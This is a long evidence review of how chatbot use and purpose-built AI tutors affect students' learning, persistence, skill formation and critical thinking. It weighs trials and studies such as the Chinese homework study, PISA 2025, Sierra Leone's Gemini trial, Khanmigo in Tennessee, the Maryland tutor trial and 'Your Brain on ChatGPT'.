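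About 66% of students reported using AI for maths and 55% for English, but only 30 to 40% for each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses were in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, where AI users' scores fell by 27% on average. If 40% of all students used AI for politics, that is only half of the AI users. Their scores would have had to fall by 54% to produce that average, unless outsourcing in one subject also lowered marks in others or students under-reported their use.

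If 80% of the county's students use AI and each loses 20%, the county's average score should fall by 16%. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that it had fallen by 9.9% by June 2025, up from 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. Their figure is lower than 16% because many students had started using AI recently and had not yet suffered the full loss. They calculated it from the estimated effect and the share of users, so it is not an independent check on that effect. A better test would compare the county's entrance-exam results with those of other counties in the province where fewer students used AI, since all students in the province sit the same papers. The study does not make this comparison.

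These doubts are more about how large the loss is than whether there is one. The trial in Turkey also found a loss, heavier users in China lost more, and short homework times, high homework marks and low exam marks are together hard to explain unless students were having chatbots do their homework. The estimated loss of 16% after five months may be too high, but it would have to be very far off for the true effect to be zero.

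### Students who kept up their study time

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment, as long as many students without AI. They got higher homework marks than those students and similar exam marks. Their earlier exam scores were close to average, so they had not been stronger students to begin with. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the time most users spend learning but not how much they learn per minute. Henkel similarly suggests that the roughly one in five users who avoided a loss used AI as an aid.

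This finding is a weak defence of chatbots because AI seems to harm learning mainly by shortening homework time, so comparing students who spent equal time leaves out most of the harm. If chatbots led eight students in ten to stop practising, the other two might do as well as they would have without AI, but the class as a whole would still learn less. The students who kept up their study time also got no measurable benefit from AI in exams. AI users stopped making the greatest effort, and six months after starting, none of them spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment.

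It is also unclear whether making the other students work longer would restore what they lost. Those who kept up their hours may have had closer supervision, or may have known better how to learn with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues warn that in the second case, requiring more time on homework may not be enough.

### What PISA 2025 found

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. *Student school life and beyond* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 14% of students never or almost never used chatbots for any of the schoolwork purposes in the survey, and about one in five used them almost daily.

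Students who did not use AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment, scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* equates this with about one year of schooling. Students who never used AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower, so family background is unlikely to explain the gap.

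Among students who used AI to summarise texts or research a new topic, those who did so between once a month and twice a week outscored both those who did so at most twice a year and those who did so almost every day. Their lead was smaller for drafting. The survey also asked how often students used AI "to help me learn". Students who did this weekly scored about the same as non-users of similar social background, while those who did it daily or only occasionally scored lower.

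These correlations do not show that moderate use helps students or that daily use harms them. Well-organised students, for example, may be more likely to use a chatbot once a week and do most of the work themselves. The OECD warns that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" and may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it.

The news article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) goes beyond what the OECD's data can show when it reports that PISA found AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills". Average scores in OECD member countries reached their lowest recorded levels in 2025, but they have been falling since 2003, according to the same article. Students also reported spending 11% less time on homework than in 2022. Using AI to do the work may have contributed to that, but schools may also have set less homework.

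### Trials in which students learned more

The American trial by Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of the Turkish one. Access to ordinary chatbots raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The estimate is imprecise. If access had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance in about one trial in 30.

The students with AI spent no less time studying. They spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the task more. Their estimates of how much AI had raised their scores were close to the measured gain. Students in the Turkish trial, however, had not noticed their loss. Users can sometimes judge a chatbot's effect on their learning accurately, but they may miss the harm when it occurs.

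Practice with AI has also improved later work without it. In *Learning not Cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had adults practise writing cover letters, some with an AI writing tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters afterwards without help. In a further experiment, people who could only read an AI-written letter improved about as much as those who used the tool, so most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example.

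### Why the results differ

A good example teaches more in some tasks than in others. A cover letter is short, and a reader can see and copy what makes it work. A finished solution to a maths problem leaves out the hard part, which is deciding what to try. The undergraduates in the American trial were learning about an unfamiliar topic, where a clear explanation helps directly. The Turkish students had to learn to carry out a procedure themselves, and a chatbot that did it for them took away their practice.

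Whether students gain anything by finishing early matters at least as much. The American students put their phones away and worked under supervision. They had to stay in the session for at least 50 minutes, they knew a test was coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. Having a chatbot write the essay would not have given them a free evening, so they had good reason to spend the saved time on learning. The Chinese students could submit a chatbot's answers and do something else, and their exam was weeks or years away.

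Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and report an average gain of 0.18 SD. The gains often came from systems designed to coach, while the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. Many of these experiments tested guided or purpose-built systems, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager uses a general-purpose chatbot alone at home. Despite its weaknesses, the Chinese study is closer to this ordinary use than any of the trials.

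Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to closed-book exams, telling students how outsourcing their work to a chatbot harms their learning, and having parents and teachers monitor study time instead of homework marks. Schools could test these changes in randomized trials even where almost everyone already has a chatbot. If students kept their chatbots but practised more and did better in exams, that would show that much of the current learning loss comes from the way schools reward homework.

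## Do AI tutors built for teaching improve learning?

Developers of AI tutors try to keep students from letting the AI do their practice for them. In the Turkish trial, the version with safeguards prevented the learning loss but did not improve learning. Other trials have tested whether AI tutors can produce a gain.

### What a tutor does differently

Suppose a pupil has to find the area of a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 8, and answers 48. A general-purpose chatbot would normally explain that the area is half the base times the height and give the answer, 24, which the pupil can copy. A purpose-built tutor would ask how the pupil got 48. When the pupil types "6 times 8", the tutor replies that this is the area of a rectangle and asks how the triangle compares with it. The pupil still has to notice that the triangle takes up half the rectangle. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and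 Low, 2026) gives an example much like this from Khanmigo, a tutor made by the American non-profit Khan Academy.

Some developers build AI tutors by instructing an ordinary model not to reveal answers, while others train the model further for teaching. Older teaching software also gave hints, but its developers wrote them in advance, so it could not respond to what a particular pupil had misunderstood.

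AI tutors are attractive mainly because they cost less than human tutors. Human tutoring raises results by about 0.3 SD on average, according to research cited by Oreopoulos and Low, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at roughly $15. Maths practice software without a language model generally raises results by 0.05 to 0.20 SD, so AI tutors have to produce larger gains than that to justify the claims made for them.

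### Four trials with favourable results

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Length | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | 194 undergraduates | Active-learning classes | Two lessons | About twice the learning gain |
| World Bank, Nigeria | Senior secondary pupils | No extra sessions | Six weeks | +0.23 SD in English |
| LearnLM on Eedi, UK | 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 | Human tutors or prewritten hints | Seven weeks | 66.2% correct on the next topic, against 60.7% with human tutors |
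| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Ordinary maths lessons | Eight weeks | +0.258 SD in maths |

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had Harvard students each learn one physics topic from an AI tutor at home and another in class, in random order. The students learned more in less time with the tutor, so extra study time cannot explain the result. The classes were well-designed active-learning sessions, which made the comparison demanding.

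*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of the Harvard data, estimates that a student with a typical starting score of 2.75 points would reach about 3.6 after the class and 4.3 after the tutor. "Twice the gain" therefore means an improvement of 1.5 points instead of 0.85, which makes the final score only 19% higher. Students took the test straight after the lesson, and gains on a test of one lesson tend to be much larger than gains in a year-end exam. The researchers had also built the tutor themselves. According to the American broadcaster KQED, they scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial gives little idea of how much students would use the tutor by choice.

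*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports the World Bank's trial, in which pupils practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot while teachers guided them. Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot and acted as a tutor only because of how teachers had pupils use it. The often-quoted gain of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered computer skills and knowledge of AI, and the gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. The comparison pupils had no extra sessions, so six weeks of after-school English with a teacher and no AI might have produced some or all of the gain.

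The British trial tested LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. Pupils who got a question wrong on the maths platform Eedi received either prewritten hints, a text chat with a human tutor or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the replies. Expert tutors checked every draft before sending it. They approved 76.4% with little or no editing, according to FutureEd, an American research centre.

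That approval rate is impressive, but nobody knows how pupils would have done if the remaining quarter of the drafts had reached them unedited. The estimated lead over human tutors is also imprecise because the trial had only 165 pupils, and it was measured on questions about the next topic, not on an exam months later. Eedi, which ran the trial with Google, describes it as "a small first study".

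### A closer look at Sierra Leone

The largest of these trials tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives hints. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose which maths classes in each school and grade would use it in half their lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same training. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the aim, pupils worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

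Google designed the trial and reported the results, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The margin of error around the average gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

Gemini was supposed to replace ordinary maths lessons without adding to them, but some classes probably had extra maths. The normal timetable of four 45-minute periods a week comes to 24 hours over eight weeks. Google asked for 12 hours with Gemini, and some classes logged more than 24. The average was about 15 hours, so these classes were not typical, but they may have contributed to the gain.

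Google equates the gain over eight weeks in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This assumes that pupils in poorer countries normally progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a conversion for American pupils that treats 0.11 SD as three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months.

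It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the AI. Google credits the whole programme, including the teachers' planning and the work in pairs, and says it "is not a technological fix". A comparison group with the same lesson plan and devices, but ordinary practice software instead of Gemini, would have shown what the AI contributed.

### What does the AI add to ordinary practice?

Two trials in Hamilton County, Tennessee, come closer to answering this question. In the first, Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice and other software. Both groups attended the same number of sessions, so the programme added no teaching time.

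In a randomized trial, Khan Academy's programme of AI tutoring and practice exercises raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimate was 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy but had no part in the trial, prefers the second figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stayed in it, but neither figure separates the tutor's effect from that of the exercises.

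The gain was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Eames and colleagues, cited by Oreopoulos and Low, had estimated about 0.005 SD per hour for Khan Academy without the AI tutor, and about 0.009 SD in the classes that used their practice time best. The new result falls between the two, so there is no sign that Khanmigo added much to the exercises. Pupils had little chance to benefit from Khanmigo because the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

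The second trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), varied only whether pupils had an AI tutor. More than 6,000 pupils spent a lesson on a practice platform called NUMI, and a random half also had the tutor beside the exercises. Those with the tutor worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

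Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on, which gave them a reason to understand the tutor's help. In that group, pupils with the tutor did about three percentage points better a week later on the question that matched the first exercise. They did no better on material they had not practised. The three-point difference is only marginally significant, but it is about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic. If it is real, an AI tutor can improve on good software, though this gain from one lesson is much smaller than the gains at Harvard.

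### The University of Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland found that offering an AI tutor made students' results worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and their 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The instructors had volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose 15 of them to add the university's Virtual Study Assistant to their course websites. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor had selected.

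In comparisons between sections of the same course, students offered the assistant received final grades 0.37 SD lower than students who were not. A loss of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Recorded participation on the course website, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower among students offered the assistant.

The loss in grades was smaller, at 0.29 SD, in the full sample, which also includes comparisons between instructors of similar but not identical courses. That loss was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The October 2026 abstract, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger figure.

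Liu and colleagues also sorted the students' requests. About 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, and 11.3% were for practice or test preparation. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work, which human tutors spend much of a session giving. An explanation can help someone learn, so the 73.8% does not show that students were avoiding effort, and Liu and colleagues do not claim it does.

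By default, the assistant gave students answers, though it also had a mode that guided them towards an answer. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only two instructors had this mode switched on at the end of term. So for most students, the product worked much like an ordinary chatbot with access to the course materials.

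Bartanen's main objection is that hardly any students used the assistant. Only about 15% of those with access tried it, and about 40% of those who tried it had a single session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.37 SD would mean each user lost about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15). That would take a student from the 50th percentile to below the 1st, which is not believable. Bartanen argues that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings on this ground alone.

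The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the losses also appeared among students who had access to the assistant but never used it. If those losses are real, offering the assistant must have changed something else about the courses. For example, students may have taken an official chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. But students in the other sections could use ChatGPT too, so this explanation needs evidence that offering the assistant increased ChatGPT use.

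Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. Some grade more generously than others, and some put more quizzes and discussions online, which raises recorded participation regardless of the students. With only 30 instructors, random assignment may not balance these habits between the groups. If instructors' average grades had a standard deviation of 0.5 student SDs without the assistant, the average grades of two random groups of 15 instructors would differ by at least 0.29 student SDs about one time in nine. Comparing sections of the same course controls for subject but not for instructor. Adding more students to each class would not help, because an instructor's habits affect the whole class.

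Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, describe the Maryland study as covering over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, more than the paper analyses. The difference may be harmless, but if instructors dropped out after the random draw, the two groups may have become less alike.

The trial used GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when the trial began, and current models are much more capable. A better model might attract more students and give them better help, but the model's age cannot explain why grades fell among students who never asked it anything.

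The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, and stronger evidence that most students ignore an assistant that a university simply adds to the course website. The university similarly concludes that providing access "is not, by itself, an instructional intervention".

### How much good evidence is there?

Stanford's review found only 20 high-quality causal studies. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues' summary of the review, AI often improves pupils' work while they have access to it, but evidence on what pupils can later do without it is limited and mixed. Tools that guide pupils' reasoning look more promising than general-purpose chatbots. The Tennessee and Maryland trials, whose results came out after the review, are among the largest so far but do not make the overall evidence much more favourable.

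Averaging many studies does not make up for the shortage of good ones. One widely read meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, reported large learning gains from ChatGPT, but the journal that published it later retracted it. Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. If ten studies test students while they can still use a chatbot and two test them without it, the average mainly reflects how well the chatbot does the work.

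The teams at Harvard and Google tested tutors they had built themselves, and they found larger gains than the independent trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee did. The pupils, tests and lessons also differed, so the gap does not prove bias. But a school considering a tutor should expect results closer to Tennessee's, which come from ordinary classes over two years, unless it can also reproduce the teaching that surrounded the tutor in the other trials.

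### Supervision

An adult organised or watched over the AI sessions in all four of the favourable trials. Without that, many pupils do not start. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils assigned to use it on their own never did, despite having session time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes. Pupils who had a human tutor to keep them engaged used the platform more, but according to Oreopoulos and Low their reading results were no better.

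Getting pupils to log in is therefore not enough. The teachers in Sierra Leone also planned the lessons and led the discussion afterwards. Their pupils' habits improved. The share of questions to Gemini that sought a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, according to Google DeepMind's Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

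### Who chooses the task

A pupil who needs help with fractions may not know to ask for it, but a teacher can assign the right problems. Teachers in Deer Valley, Arizona, did this with a maths tutor called Goblins, which was available to 6,000 middle-school pupils during the 2025–26 school year. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

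Jing Liu worked on both this study and the one in Maryland, and Barshay presents the two as a contrast. They are hard to compare, because nobody randomly assigned pupils in Arizona to use Goblins. Teachers decided which pupils would get it, and the pupils who did more problems may simply have been keener on maths. The level of use is more informative than the test scores. Half of the pupils in the Arizona study kept up two problems a week, which is notable because pupils often ignore educational software, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week or more.

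A randomised trial with students learning to program in Python provides better evidence on the choice of task. All the students had the same AI tutor, which withheld answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, while the software kept adjusting the difficulty for the other half to suit each student. The second group did 0.15 SD better in the final exam, with no extra teaching time, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*. This gain, which came only from better-chosen problems, is about twice the yearly gain from the whole Khanmigo programme.

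### Voluntary use

Restrictions on a tutor matter less when students have a good reason to learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. As in the American trial by Contractor and Reyes, these students had little to gain from letting the AI do the work.

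Most schoolchildren have weaker reasons to make an effort. In Tennessee, 96% of the pupils in the second-year usage data tried Khanmigo, but only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The most common message was a bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

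In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be active throughout practice, but the new version came too late for the trial.

Homework is a harder test for AI tutors than any of these classrooms, because a pupil at home who finds a tutor's questions tiresome can open a general-purpose chatbot and get the answer at once. To find out whether tutors make pupils less likely to hand their homework to a chatbot, researchers would need to give tutors to a random half of pupils for a school year, leave everyone free to use other chatbots, and compare the two groups in a closed-book exam.

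## Does relying on a language model weaken concentration, persistence and independent thinking?

Critics fear that relying on LLMs wears down the abilities people need to learn or judge anything. That would be harder to repair than a term of outsourced homework, which a student can still make up later. The dispute is largely about cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Someone who writes a shopping list offloads memory, while someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals also offloads the planning.

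### Concentration, persistence, checking and skill

Suppose a trainee accountant goes through a company's accounts with a chatbot. She needs sustained attention to concentrate on the pages for an hour, persistence to keep working on a total that will not add up, and critical checking to notice that the chatbot has explained the total wrongly. To prepare the accounts without the chatbot, she also needs skill. She could lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, she might concentrate for the whole hour and still accept a false explanation.

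News reports often confuse concentration, persistence and independent thinking. *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (roughly, "Ten minutes of AI and human concentration suffers"), a 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, describes experiments that counted correct answers and skipped problems but did not measure concentration.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether using LLMs weakens sustained attention, though researchers have run randomised trials on persistence and skill, and experiments on whether people accept wrong answers. A direct test would randomly assign people to use chatbots heavily or not at all for some months. Everyone would then spend half an hour watching a screen for a rare signal, and the researchers would count how many each person missed as time went on.

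The claim that chatbots shorten attention spans is so far a guess, because even the closest studies don't test it. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), 40 people rated their own mental engagement, and those who had used ChatGPT averaged 2.95 out of 5, against 4.19 for the others. But people who make less effort while a chatbot does the work have not necessarily lost the ability to concentrate. *Social Media Engagement, ChatGPT Use, and Mind Wandering among Students* (2026) surveyed 1,027 people and found that heavier social media use went with more mind wandering, while ChatGPT use went with greater mental flexibility. Neither correlation shows a cause. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tracked people's eyes during a game and found that novices shifted their gaze to the chat window more than experts did, but this doesn't show how long they can concentrate.

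### Ten minutes of AI help

The evidence on persistence is better. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result. After about ten minutes, they removed the AI and gave everyone the same three problems to work on without help. Participants could press a button to skip any problem.

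| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% after AI help, 74% after working alone | 20% against 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% against 77% | 10% against 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% against 89% | 8% against 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is hard to trust. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but those with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the people who had worked alone, the AI group would have averaged 56%, almost exactly its actual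 score, even if AI had harmed nobody.

In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used only those results to decide who could do fractions. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The researchers also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case losing a sidebar was enough to put people off. With these changes, the gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (0.20 SD), or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

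The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The gap in skipping reappeared, though the numbers were small, with roughly 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the other. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

How people use the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had worked alone. The 12% who had ignored the AI solved the most, 89%. They were probably keener or more able from the start, so the differences between these groups partly reflect the people in them. The groups did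 not differ significantly on three easy problems beforehand, but such a short test could easily miss a difference.

### Does skipping a problem mean lost persistence?

Participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and skipping let them finish sooner. Liu and colleagues paid them a flat fee of $2.60 or $3.40 and stressed in the instructions that it did not depend on their answers. The researchers nevertheless treat skipping as a sign of lost motivation, because a wrong answer carried no penalty.

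The flat fee alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups received it. But people who have just watched a machine solve 11 fraction problems may reasonably see less point in doing the twelfth by hand. Skipping it would not necessarily show that they had become less persistent people.

Lack of practice is another possible explanation. The people working alone had done about a dozen fraction problems by hand, and one of the three final problems was identical to one they had practised. Those who had copied answers would have found the final problems slower and harder, and may have skipped them for that reason. Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for the reading experiment, because five short passages are unlikely to make anyone a better reader.

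In all three experiments, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in correct answers. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up can explain at most about half of the loss. The rest came from problems people tried but got wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI might reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so ordinary work feels slow. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do unaided, and may give up on problems they could have solved. Both are plausible, but the experiments tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day. In the American trial by Contractor and Reyes, where correct answers earned lottery tickets, students who had used AI did better on later unaided tests. A useful next experiment would pay half the participants for each correct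 answer and repeat the test a week later. If the gap disappeared with payment, it would mean that people mostly skipped problems because they thought the work wasn't worthwhile.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects a professional skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks that involved making a program handle several jobs at once. The programmers had to use Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

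The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD, which is enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The largest difference was in debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Fixing those errors probably accounted for much of what people learned about the library.

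The AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns in how people used the AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
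| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for concepts or explanations averaged about 69%. These figures imply that the programmers without AI averaged about 66%, so people could apparently use the chatbot without learning less. But the groups are tiny, and a programmer who already understands the subject may ask better questions. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot this way to find out whether doing so protects learning.

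The pilot studies also show how tempting it is to use AI. In one, 35% of the people told to work without it used it anyway. In the next, after a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

### Do working professionals lose skills?

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse after they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which novices never become good. The Trio experiment concerns never-skilling. A programmer with ten years' experience might forget very little by using the same chatbot.

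The evidence on deskilling that Liu and colleagues cite includes a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several medical centres. In it, Budzyń and colleagues warned that the doctors risked losing skill after working with AI. The AI helps doctors spot suspicious tissue in images and is not a language model. The study was also observational, so other changes at the centres could have affected the doctors' performance.

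Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, researching and working by trial and error. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI gained less skill, though this may be because struggling students relied on it more.

A stronger workplace study would use a difference-in-differences design. It would test professionals' skills without AI assistance before and after some of their employers introduced AI, then compare the change in their scores with the change among professionals whose employers had not. The test would also have to cover skills that the job still requires. Forgetting a library's exact commands matters little if nobody needs to remember them any more, but a programmer who supervises AI-written code still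 needs to find its errors.

### Accepting wrong answers

When an LLM is wrong, the ability to check its answer matters most, because its mistakes can be as fluent as its correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants answered questions and rated their confidence before an AI adviser argued for a correct or an incorrect answer. The adviser more easily swayed people who scored higher on a general scale of susceptibility to persuasion. This link was statistically reliable when the researchers combined the three experiments that used the scale, but in only one of the three when analysed separately. Being swayed was most clearly linked to a low liking for effortful thinking.

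AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial reason to be accurate. Someone who repeats a chatbot's mistake has no reason to look up the answer, as they might have if they had admitted they didn't know.

Still, it can be sensible to accept some wrong answers from a tool that is usually right. Suppose a person working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right, and a chatbot gets 90. Someone who accepts all the chatbot's answers gets 90. Someone who corrects five of its ten mistakes, but also replaces ten of its correct answers with wrong ones, gets 85. More scepticism helps only if people can tell which answers to doubt. The balance changes when mistakes are dangerous, as with a drug dose, because catching five serious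 errors may justify ten needless checks.

These experiments measure how people respond to advice, not whether using chatbots makes them worse at judging it. The evidence that it does is mostly correlational. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarises a study by Gerlich of 666 people. Heavier AI users in the study did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. AI use may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike thinking things through may also turn to AI more.

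### What the brain recordings can show

The best-known study in this debate, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded 54 people's brain activity while they wrote essays in sessions spread over four months. In the first three sessions, participants wrote with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT.

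The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate connectivity, or how well the signal at one electrode statistically predicts the signal at another. Overall, connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group with no tool. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them minutes later. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had written unaided throughout. Kosmyna and colleagues call the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

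Kosmyna herself told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It may reflect deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or mental overload, so it does not measure how well someone thinks. Another EEG study, *The cognitive impacts of large language model interactions on problem solving*, recorded brain signals from 12 people and interpreted them as signs that GPT-4 reduced mental load and increased attention.

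In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise more specific problems with the original study's statistics. The study counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weak brain activity. Its researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they allowed for chance findings. Stanković and colleagues estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. With 18 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is almost one standard deviation or more.

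The poor quoting is easier to explain than the brain recordings, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences a machine wrote for them. If the task was meant to teach them the material, that is a real loss. But the search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tool, which does not fit the idea that each increase in outside help creates more debt. The fourth session is also weak evidence of lasting harm, because the people who had never used a tool had already practised writing unaided in three sessions and the ChatGPT group had not.

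### Do LLMs make people write and think alike?

Relying on LLMs could harm a group even if it harms no individual user. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that LLMs push people towards the same language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. Models learn the most common patterns in their training text, and further training to please human raters makes the models' answers less varied. Hundreds of millions of people write with the help of the same few models, and their writing becomes training text for later ones.

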